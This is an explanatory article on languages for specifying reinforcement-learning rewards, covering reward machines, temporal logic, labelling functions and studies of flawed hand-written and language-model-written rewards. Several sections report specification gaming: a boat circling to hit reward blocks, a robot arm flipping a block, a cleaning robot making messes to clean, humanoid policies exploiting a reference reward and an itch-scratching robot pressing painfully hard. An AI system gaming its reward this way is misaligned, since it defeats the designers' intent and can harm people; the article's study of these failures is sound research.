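# What a Language for Specifying Reinforcement-Learning Rewards Must Support

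## Rewards, histories and the list of requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Game levels and camera images don't come with rewards, so a programmer must write a rule that turns events into numbers, and that rule determines what the agent pursues. A reward specification language is a notation for writing such rules. It may be an ordinary programming language, a logic, or a diagram of states and arrows. The requirements for this notation depend on what people want agents to do, and most of them can be derived from four ordinary instructions in a small game.

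### States, actions and returns

At each step the environment is in some state. In a grid world, a game on a board of squares, the state might consist of the agent's square, the contents of its bag and the time of day. The agent chooses an action, such as moving north, and the environment changes to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. The reward function then gives the agent a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sequence of states and actions so far in a run is the history.

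The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose finishing a bridge adds 1 to the reward and each step next to a zombie subtracts 0.2. On a short route, the agent finishes the bridge on the third step but is next to a zombie on the second. On a detour, it takes five steps and meets no zombies.

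| Route | Rewards | Return if $\gamma = 0.9$ | Return if $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0, −0.2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Detour | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the best policy takes the detour, and with $\gamma = 0.8$ it walks past the zombie. The reward function is the same in both columns. So a penalty of 0.2 has no fixed meaning by itself: how strongly it deters the agent depends on the other rewards and on the discount. (Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over the runs its policy could produce.)

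### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward function is Markovian if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and the next state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) points out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms require rewards of this form. Many methods that infer a reward from human judgements also assume it. A Markovian reward is enough for a task like "reach the flag".

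A Markovian reward function, which depends only on the latest step, is often not enough for a household chore. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door, where the reward is due only once the whole chore is complete. Suppose the state records only the robot's position and whether the door is open. One robot opens the door, takes out the peas and closes the door, while another just opens and closes it. Their last steps are identical, so a Markovian reward function has to give both robots the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent can earn it repeatedly by opening and closing the door, and if it is zero, the agent earns nothing for finishing the chore.

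Whether a reward is Markovian depends on the state it is paired with, so adding one true-or-false entry to the state, "something has come out since the door last opened", would make this reward Markovian again. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the 1996 paper that attached rewards to formulas about behaviour over time, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that designers can usually find a state description that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The reward may depend on facts that this description leaves out. In their example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier, but an old request doesn't affect how the robot moves. Designers can add the missing history by hand, but Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove thought that doing it well takes considerable cleverness, especially if the designer also wants to keep the number of states small.

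Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markovian reward function that expresses them. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and the state contains only the agent's coordinates. No Markovian reward makes the four acceptable policies better than every other policy. A smaller example shows how this can happen. An agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable orders optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so using the same action twice is optimal too.

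Such cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a handful of states, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable Markovian reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds such a reward when one exists and reports failure otherwise. Whether one exists depends on how the state is described. If the grid's state also recorded the previous move, a Markovian reward for repeating that move would suffice.

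Adding memory is the general remedy for rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine provides this memory in a standard form, using finitely many internal states to track events and output rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into an ordinary one. *RM-VLM* (2026) states formally that the reward is Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The policy also needs access to that memory, since an agent standing in front of an open freezer has to know whether it has already taken the peas.

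A non-Markovian reward function assigns a number to every possible history. There are infinitely many histories, so the function can't be written out as a table and needs a language to describe it. Bacchus and colleagues specified rewards as a finite set of pairs $(r_1 : \varphi_1), \dots, (r_n : \varphi_n)$, each attaching a number to a formula, and Camacho and colleagues kept this scheme. After each step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers $r_i$ whose formulas $\varphi_i$ are satisfied by the history so far.

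The formulas need a small vocabulary. *Skill Machines* (2022) gives a compact version with "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time:

- A proposition is a named true-or-false feature of a step. *near_zombie* is true when a zombie is close by. (A procedure known as the labelling function decides which propositions hold.)
- Next: "next, *at_shed*" means that the agent is in the shed one step from now.
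- Always: "always *has_bag*" means that the agent has its bag at every step.
- Eventually: "eventually *got_wood*" means that the agent gets wood at some step, now or later.
- Until: "*at_shed* until *daylight*" means that the agent is in the shed at every step before daylight comes.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. For coffee delivery, the automaton can stay in one state until the agent has the coffee, then in a second state until the agent reaches the office, when it accepts.

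### Four instructions and what they demand

Camacho and colleagues took their examples from a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The agent gathers raw materials such as wood, iron and gems, works them at a factory, toolshed or workbench, and has to cope with zombies at night. In paraphrase, the instructions are:

- **E1.** Make a bridge: gather wood and iron, in either order, and then use the factory.
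- **E2.** When it is night, stay in the shed until it gets light.
- **E3.** Keep away from zombies at all times.
- **E4.** As long as gems lie on the ground, put them in the bag. Whenever the bag is full, deliver the gems to the shed and fetch an empty bag.

Each instruction has its own number, the reward for satisfying it. To let a programmer write all four instructions, a language would need the following.

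| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reference to states and actions | E2 is about where the agent is and what time it is; E1 also involves something the agent does, since standing in the factory is different from using it |
| Behaviour extended over time | E1 puts the factory after the materials |
| Negation | E3 describes something that must not happen |
| Conditions | E2 applies only at night |
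| Loops | E4 repeats for as many rounds as there are gems |
| Composition | E1 joins two errands whose order is free, and one agent may have to follow all four instructions together |
| Readability | Somebody has to check that the formal version still means what the English meant |

The first five rows follow a single sentence in *LTL and Beyond*, where Camacho and colleagues conclude from the four instructions that programmers need languages for "conditional or even negated temporally extended properties over states and/or actions", sometimes with looping. Composition comes from the same paper, which lists it among the advantages of formal languages.

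The instructions differ in how much memory they need, and they may need less than the paper's framing suggests. A penalty for every step near a zombie is Markovian and discourages the behaviour that E3 forbids. Memory becomes necessary if the agent is rewarded for staying clear of zombies during the whole run, because a lapse on the second step must then affect the reward on the hundredth. In E1, a state that includes the contents of the bag already records most of the relevant past. The features a language needs to express a specification therefore depend partly on what the state contains and when the reward is given.

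The list is also a minimum because it is based on only four examples from one game. None of them sets a deadline, although Bacchus and colleagues treated "respond within *k* steps of the request" as a typical requirement. None requires an open-ended count either. E4 comes close, but it uses the proposition "the bag is full" instead of an explicit count. This avoids a limitation that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines*: a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state.

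Readability has less support than the other rows. Camacho and colleagues write that the syntax of reward machines may not allow "programmer-friendly" specification of every behaviour, and they call one of the logics they survey more "user-friendly" than another. These are plausible judgements by experts in formal languages, but the paper's experiments measured how fast agents learned and had no programmers as subjects. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) makes a similar claim in a sentence of background, calling formal languages an "intuitive and expressive interface" for specifying tasks. A proof can establish whether a reward machine can represent E1, but only a test with people can show whether a programmer who reads the machine will recognise E1 in it.

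### Three ways in which a language can be better

A new language may let people specify more kinds of rewards, make it easier to specify rewards correctly, or help the agent learn from them. Papers on reward specification often claim more than one of these benefits, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Expressiveness is the part that theory handles best. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, counting one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. They settled all 289 ordered pairs and found that no single way was clearly the most expressive. Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of "next" and "until" over infinite histories, can each express a task that the other cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026)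 ranks reward machines below LTL, arguing that they cannot state conditions on an infinite sequence. The two works most likely differ because they measure different things. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, whereas a reward machine adds up discounted numbers, which matter when the test is how finely a language can rank policies.

Two languages can express the same things and still differ in how easy they are to use correctly. Camacho and colleagues discuss two logics for finite histories, LDLf and LTL-RE, which have exactly the same expressive power, and they prefer the syntax of LTL-RE. If they are right, a programmer who switches to LTL-RE can't specify anything new but will make fewer mistakes. This matters because programmers commonly struggle with reward functions as tasks grow longer and more complex, and experts get them wrong too.

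Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish reward's role in defining the task from its possible role in providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent find a solution. A specification can be correct and still useless if the agent receives a single reward at the end of a long task and almost never reaches it. The structure of the language can help the agent learn without any change to the task. Camacho and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on the same tasks. One received the reward machine's current state as an extra input. Another kept a separate estimate of future reward for each machine state and updated all of them after every step, using the reward each state would have given for that step. The second learned markedly faster, although the rewards had exactly the same meaning.

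Subramani and colleagues report a trade-off between the first and third of these gains. The most expressive formalisms they compare, such as an arbitrary ranking of all policies, can express anything the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is tractable to optimise in general. They do not compare how easily people can write correct specifications in each of the 17 formalisms.

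## Why rewards written by hand go wrong

People usually write rewards by trial and error. They write a formula in ordinary code, train an agent, look at what it does and change the formula. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and company laboratories, all of whom had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from somebody else's reward function, and seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in a reward. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent or plotting its performance, and only two scored example runs.

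The survey shows how common the habit is but not whether it does harm. To find out, the researchers needed a task simple enough that they could calculate the right behaviour and compare it with the behaviour that people's rewards produced.

### A grid with food and water

The experiment used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. At each step it moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many steps as possible.

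A reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 for every other step expresses this goal exactly. That reward is Markovian, so missing memory can't explain anything that went wrong in the study.

Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously reward the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents under each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state, and counted the fed steps over 2,000 training runs. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and compared how the reward functions ranked before and after the change.

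Reward functions ranked under different training settings came out in almost unrelated orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. It was 0.11 when only the learning rate changed, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates. One reward function gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. When the researchers retrained agents with it 1,000 times, the average number of fed steps, out of 400,000, was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

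Switching the learning algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. For both algorithms in the sixth pair, the best reward was the plain one that gives 1 for being fed.

These scores count fed steps during training, so a low score can mean that the agent learned slowly, not that the reward describes the wrong task. But the experiment does show that a reward's success with one algorithm and one discount is weak evidence of how it will do with others. A designer who adjusts a reward until the agent behaves as intended may be fitting it to the algorithm, which the researchers call overfitting.

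### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to solve the game. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since a thorough course on the subject was enough to qualify. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train agents while thinking aloud. The ten best entries earned a bonus.

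The researchers checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy directly, so that no learning algorithm could distort the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. The instructions had told participants that the corners were random.

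The study's other headline figure, that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards, refers to 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout. The researchers trained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person beat it by a wide margin with any of the three. One participant abandoned a reward that yielded 138,092 fed steps with one of the algorithms for another that yielded 1,031. The 68% is less firm than the 53% because the test leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant had used, so it doesn't distinguish a reward tuned too closely to one algorithm from a bad choice at the end of the hour.

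Nearly everyone (97%) also added reward shaping, extra rewards meant to guide the agent, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. This was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

### Scoring states one at a time

The recordings suggest that so many rewards failed because participants judged each state and action in isolation, while the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the run. Booth and colleagues call such scoring myopic. About five in six participants scored the states by how good they looked, from the highest number for the best to the lowest for the worst. Participant 25 gave 1 to fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to fed but thirsty and −1 to hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but with these rewards the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the run ends. Only 30% of participants mentioned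 rewards adding up.

A simplified calculation shows how a sensible ranking produces the wrong policy. Suppose food and water are 6 steps apart and ignore discounting. The agent earns 1 when it is fed and not thirsty, $x$ when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is hungry and thirsty. An agent that behaves as intended repeats a round trip:

- It walks 6 steps to the food, earning $x$ on each.
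- It eats for 10 steps on average before thirst arises, earning 1 on each.
- It walks 6 steps back and spends 1 step drinking, earning 0 throughout.

That makes $10 + 6x$ in 23 steps. An agent that never leaves the water is free of thirst about nine-tenths of the time and earns about $0.9x$ a step. Staying at the water pays better when

$$0.9x > \frac{10 + 6x}{23}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x > \frac{10}{14.7} \approx 0.68.$$

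| $x$ | Eating and refilling, per step | Staying at the water, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Every row ranks the states in the same order, but the best policy changes between the second and third rows. The threshold also depends on how far apart the two locations are on the map. On the smaller of the study's two grids, it is about 0.81 at the shortest distance, 3 steps, and about 0.58 at the longest, 9 steps. So the same reward can pass when the locations are in adjacent corners and fail when they are in opposite corners.

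The calculation makes the designer's task look easier than it is because it assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. Accounting for that thirst lowers the 6-step threshold to between 0.5 and 0.6 and the 9-step threshold to roughly 0.4.

Participants' actual rewards fit this picture once they are on the same scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if all runs have the same length, a condition that Knox spells out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. On that scale, Participant 25's rewards correspond to $x = 0.65$ and Participant 23's to about 0.52. Participant 23's reward worked in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. This participant had even remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent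 at the water, so knowing that rewards accumulate was evidently not enough to see where the threshold lay.

Booth and colleagues suggest myopic scoring as a possible cause, but their evidence is what participants said, not an experiment that changed how participants reasoned. Given how many participants ranked states by appeal and how many submitted a valid reward, at least nine must have done both. The calculation also explains this, because ranking is harmless as long as the in-between numbers happen to be low enough.

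### Boats, blocks and cars

Agents had been exposing such mistakes for years. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In a boat-racing game, the designers wanted the agent to finish quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. As in Hungry Thirsty, a reward that looked sensible each time it was given added up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

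Another of their examples went wrong because of an omission rather than a misjudged sum. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. The designers had left out the requirement that the red block be upright and directly above the blue one.

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reports "near-universal flaws" in published reward functions for self-driving cars. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The parked car should rank higher. In Knox's example, the reward is +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, so a car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets +3, while the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine published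 rewards that allowed the comparison gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The papers behind these rewards are several years old, so the count doesn't measure current practice, but the way researchers designed the rewards is familiar. Thirteen of the 19 papers reviewed used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the middle of its lane. In all eight cases where researchers described their design process by email, they had worked by trial and error.

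### Letting a language model do the trial and error

Language models have since taken over much of this work. Eureka, published in 2024, gives a model the task description and the environment's source code and asks for a batch of reward programs. It trains a policy with each program and keeps the one whose policy does best at the task. The model then receives a summary of how each part of that reward behaved during training and writes the next batch. Text2Reward, also from 2024, gives the model a simplified description of the environment. In one version, a person comments in plain words on videos of the trained agent.

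*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which appeared in October, compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. According to the paper, rewards from systems of this kind typically far surpass human-written ones. The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training
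- summarising the feedback to the model
- judging candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

Most of the reward programs were weighted sums of terms, and the researchers think that later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The model was therefore making the same kind of adjustment that Booth's participants made by hand, but with many more attempts. We don't know whether it also overfits its rewards to the learning algorithm, because the benchmark uses only one algorithm for each group of tasks.

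More attempts help only if the score that guides them measures the right thing. On most of the tasks, the methods with access to a score picked their candidates by the reference reward, which is the reward function supplied with the environment. That reward was easy to exploit on two tasks, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than three-quarters of the reference reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned a comparable reward. In a third task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

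The study's human evaluation relied on two of the paper's authors, who rated 257 video clips on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). On the clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips), but neither estimate is precise with so few clips. Still, two raters are enough to recognize an obvious failure, such as an agent hopping backwards instead of walking.

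### Building a reward from outcomes

Two proposals from August and September 2026 replace open-ended tinkering with a fixed procedure. In both, people compare whole runs instead of scoring individual states.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with a list of wishes and ask why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure as trip length in seconds. Because the entries on such a list soon overlap, the designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and an algorithm selects the minimum-cost set that covers everything on the list. A variable is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

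The weights come from questions about imagined runs. Suppose somebody prefers a 20-minute trip that costs 5 dollars to a 30-minute trip that is free. If $w_t$ is the penalty per minute and $w_c$ the penalty per dollar, that answer means

$$20w_t + 5w_c \le 30w_t, \quad\text{so}\quad w_t \ge 0.5\,w_c.$$

The penalty for a minute must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for 50 cents. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and the procedure chooses questions that rule out as many as possible. People answer questions about totals, so the designer never has to guess how a reward given at each step will add up.

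The paper proves properties of its algorithms but reports no experiments, and it leaves to human judgement a step that is easy to get wrong. Its driving example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which would also register an emergency stop.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a method called EARS experimentally. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their conversation produces a short list of measurable features. The method then makes up runs by drawing a total for each feature, asks which of two runs is better, and fits the feature weights to the answers. To test the learned reward, the researchers ranked 500 simulated runs by it and by a hidden true reward, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

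Asking a language model to write the reward directly worked poorly in a task about dosing insulin for a diabetes patient, where the true reward put health risks first. With no description of the goal, the model's reward had a correlation of 0.16 with the true one. A realistic description raised this to 0.27, while a very detailed one, written by a model that had seen the true reward's code, gave 0.21. With the same two descriptions, EARS reached 0.85 and 0.84. Each figure is an average of three attempts, and the results of direct prompting varied widely, but more detail in the description did little to improve the reward.

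Direct prompting did better when the true reward in a traffic task was just the average speed of all vehicles, scoring 0.94 with the realistic description and 1.00 with the detailed one. EARS did clearly worse than direct prompting in one of the 12 comparisons, which used the same traffic task with a reward that balanced speed against safe distances.

The answers in these tests came from the true reward or from a language model that had read the description, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare imagined runs that could never happen. The finished reward function is also Markovian, so it could not reward an agent for using the factory after gathering wood and iron (E1) unless the state already recorded the materials.

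### Which faults a language can remove

That limit is the kind of fault a specification language handles best, since formulas about the history and reward machines supply the missing memory.

Myopic scoring is harder to rule out. A language can encourage designers to attach numbers to finished achievements, such as a completed bridge or lap, which an agent can't collect by waiting in a favorable state. Booth and colleagues suggest that the structure of reward machines might help designers do this, but they did not test it. Designers could still attach 0.65 to "not thirsty" at every step, and the agent would go back to staying at the water.

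Clear building blocks help with mistakes like the flipped block. A proposition called *red_on_blue* states the designer's intention, which a reward based on the height of a block's face does not show. A colleague can then compare the name with the procedure that decides when the proposition is true. The procedure may still be wrong, since it is easy to miss one of the criteria when specifying an outcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

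A notation can't supply a criterion that nobody thought of. E1 specifies a bridge made from wood and iron but not where the wood should come from. If the game let the agent tear down the shed, even a perfect translation of E1 would allow it to do so, which would leave it with nowhere to spend the night. The itch-scratching robot has the same problem if its specification omits force.

Sometimes the designer doesn't yet know what the right behaviour is. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters on the same project agreed much less about whether a movement looked natural than about whether it completed the task. Questions like those of Shi and Knox can help people discover how they would trade one variable for another, such as time for money, but only if both variables are already on the list.

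## Naming states, events and actions

Before writing a formula such as "eventually *got_wood*", the programmer has to decide what counts as getting wood. That means choosing propositions and writing the labelling function that evaluates them after every step. Camacho and colleagues point out that the game's state may consist of pixels, in which case the programmer needs detectors that turn pixels into features worth rewarding.

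Camacho and colleagues define the labelling function as a map

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{P}$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P$ the chosen propositions and $2^P$ the set of all subsets of $P$. The function takes one step (the state before, the action and the state after) and returns the propositions that are true of it. If an agent with an empty bag chops a tree and gets wood, the label might be {*got_wood*, *has_wood*}. The formulas depend only on these labels, so no formula can distinguish two histories that produce the same labels.

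### What a label can depend on

Many labelling functions use less than the whole step. Camacho and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Bacchus and colleagues, evaluated formulas directly over the sequence of states. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) builds its language from statements about the current state, such as "the distance to the goal is less than 0.2". *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) defines labels on a state and an action. During training, its labelling function receives the action and the state it led to.

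Four things that can happen to a freezer door show what each choice leaves out.

| What happens | Before | Action | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the door | open | push | closed |
| A draught closes the door | open | wait | closed |
| The agent pushes a door that is already closed | closed | push | closed |
| The door jams | open | push | open |

If the label depends only on the state after the step, the top three rows look the same. Adding the action separates the draught from the rest, but closing the door still looks the same as pushing a closed one. A label that combines the action with the state before the step can't distinguish a push that works from one that jams. The label must depend on the state before, the action and the state after to separate all four rows.

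Formulas about the history can make up for some of this. "The door was open one step ago and is closed now" needs only state labels and a little memory, and Camacho and colleagues accordingly claim only that including the previous state makes it easier to refer to events such as movement. Actions are a different matter. No sequence of door positions shows whether the agent or a draught closed the door, unless the state happens to record the last action. (Some specification languages, such as Golog and TLA+, refer to actions directly.)

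A label that uses the previous state can also compare quantities, such as the agent's distance from the shed before and after a step, to show whether it has moved closer. On a small grid, a programmer could instead define a proposition for every possible distance and write a formula covering all the pairs, but no finite list would be enough for a robot whose position varies continuously. Even a label that uses the whole step doesn't establish a cause. If the agent pushes the door just as a draught slams it, the label is the same as if the push had closed it.

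A paper's formal definition of labels may be wider or narrower than what its labels use. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines labels on the whole step, but in its office example the label depends only on the square where the agent arrives. *RM-VLM* defines labels on single images, but this was not enough in one of its test worlds, where the agent walks around a room picking up boxes and balls, which then vanish. If an image shows no red box, the agent may have taken the box or may be facing the other way. The detector used in training therefore compares two consecutive images, and it runs only when the agent has just chosen the pick-up action.

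### Conditions, events and acts

*has_wood* names a condition, which stays true until something changes it. *got_wood* names an event and is true only on the step when wood enters the bag. *used_factory* names an action, because it depends on what the agent does and not just on what happens around it.

The difference matters for E1, the instruction to make a bridge. Camacho and colleagues write it with *got_wood*, *got_iron* and *used_factory*, and require the agent to get each material before a use of the factory. Suppose the agent collects both materials, spends the wood on something else and then uses the factory. The events came in the right order, so the formula is true, but there is no bridge. Requiring *has_wood* when the agent uses the factory rules out this case, but an agent that starts the run with wood then no longer has to gather any.

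*used_factory* also names a means rather than an outcome, since an agent could make something else at the factory. The proposition *made_bridge* would name the outcome, but it would also be true of a bridge built at the workbench. The English sentence mentions both the bridge and the factory, so a faithful vocabulary needs both propositions.

Confusing an event with a condition can reverse what a reward encourages. Li and colleagues repeat an earlier paper's example of a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns a reward whenever it cleans up a mess, it may learn to make a mess first. Suppose the office starts with one mess, and spilling and cleaning take one step each. Over 100 steps without discounting, two policies earn the following.

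| Reward | Clean once, then wait | Clean, spill, clean, spill… |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each clean-up | 1 | 50 |
| +1 for each step that ends with a clean office | 100 | 50 |
| +1 for each clean-up, −1 for each mess the robot makes | 1 | 0 |

The top row pays for an event that the robot can bring about as often as it likes. The middle row pays for the condition that the designer wanted, and the robot does best by leaving the office clean. In the bottom row, the penalty cancels the profit from each extra clean-up. (A robot that skips its final spill gets back to 1, which is no better than waiting. With discounting it does worse, because the penalty comes one step before the reward.)

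That penalty depends on what the robot did. If the labels covered only the state of the office, the designer would have to penalise every new mess, including those made by visitors, and the robot would have a small incentive to keep visitors out. Rewarding the condition avoids this problem in the labels but makes the reward depend more on the detector. If *office_clean* comes from a camera, the robot can make it true by pushing rubbish under a desk.

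Rewarding an event is safe when the agent can't undo the event and repeat it. For example, rewarding each gem delivery in E4 works as long as the agent can't carry delivered gems back out of the shed.

### From an instruction to a vocabulary

A designer can get from an English instruction to a list of propositions in four steps:

1. List the nouns and verbs in the instruction.
2. Decide whether each one refers to a condition, an event or an act.
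3. Fix the moment it refers to: before the step, after it, or the change between the two.
4. Run the labelling function on recorded runs and compare its output with what a person sees.

For the four instructions in the grid world, the middle two steps might give this result.

| Words | Proposition | Kind | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| collecting wood (E1) | *got_wood* | event | the bag holds more wood after the step than before |
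| using the factory (E1) | *used_factory* | act | the agent is in the factory and chooses "use" |
| make a bridge (E1) | *made_bridge* | event | there is a new bridge after the step |
| night (E2) | *is_night* | condition | it is dark after the step |
| in the shed (E2) | *at_shed* | condition | the agent is in the shed after the step |
| avoid zombies (E3) | *near_zombie* | condition | a zombie is within two squares after the step |
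| bag is full (E4) | *bag_full* | condition | the bag has no room left after the step |
| deliver the gems (E4) | *delivered* | event | gems have moved from the bag to the shed |

*RM-VLM* gives a language model sensible rules for the same job. The model should name only what the tasks mention, leaving out preconditions and intermediate steps. It should distinguish objects exactly as finely as the tasks do, avoid pairs of propositions that negate each other, and leave out propositions that count things.

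It is easy to leave out whether a proposition describes the state before or after a step, but E2 shows that the choice matters. Camacho and colleagues formalise the instruction as a rule that whenever it is night, the agent is in the shelter. The English sentence allows two readings. If both propositions describe the state after the step, an agent that is outdoors at nightfall has already broken the rule, so it must learn to go in before dark. If only *is_night* describes the state before the step, the agent has one step to get inside.

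The designer of the language must also decide whether the starting state of a run gets its own label. Parac and colleagues give it one, so a run of four actions has five labels, while the same run has four in the definition of Camacho and colleagues. Suppose *near_zombie* is defined as in the table, and an agent starts exactly two squares from a zombie and moves out of range on its first step. The agent breaks E3 only if the starting state has a label.

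Recorded runs reveal problems with choices that looked harmless on paper, such as the two squares in *near_zombie*. The recordings should include failures and attempts to cheat, because a proposition like *red_on_blue* may work perfectly whenever a robot stacks the blocks properly but fail on other runs. The designer should count misses and false alarms separately. In the room with boxes and balls, each proposition was true on about 1% of frames on average, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been about 99% accurate. Precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the detector finds) are more useful measures.

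A vocabulary can become long if every object needs its own propositions. A relational vocabulary avoids this with a schema such as *near(x)*, where *x* can stand for any zombie, tree or shed. Camacho and colleagues note that such a vocabulary is equivalent to a plain list of propositions but is shorter and shows more clearly how they are related. With 20 zombies, *near(x)* stands for 20 propositions, and E3 forbids all of them at once. The schema also shows which properties belong to the same object. If the plain propositions *near_red* and *near_circle* are both true, the agent may be near a red circle, or between a red triangle and a blue circle. "There is an *x* that is near, red and a circle" is true only in the first case.

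### When labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labelling function makes no mistakes. That assumption may be realistic in a simulator, where the program can look up whether there is wood in the bag. Parac and colleagues argue that it rarely holds for sensors or image classifiers in the real world.

Small error rates add up over a run. Suppose a detector falsely signals that a task is done on 1% of steps, independently each time. The probability of at least one false signal in 200 steps is

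$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

To bring that down to 5%, the designer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900. Real errors are correlated, because a view that triggers a false alarm once tends to trigger one every time. This may make an average run less likely to contain a false alarm than the calculation suggests, but it also means a learning agent can find such a view and keep returning to it for reward. For example, if the detector classifies a shadow on the wall as a finished bridge, the policy with the highest reward may be to go and look at the shadow instead of building a bridge.

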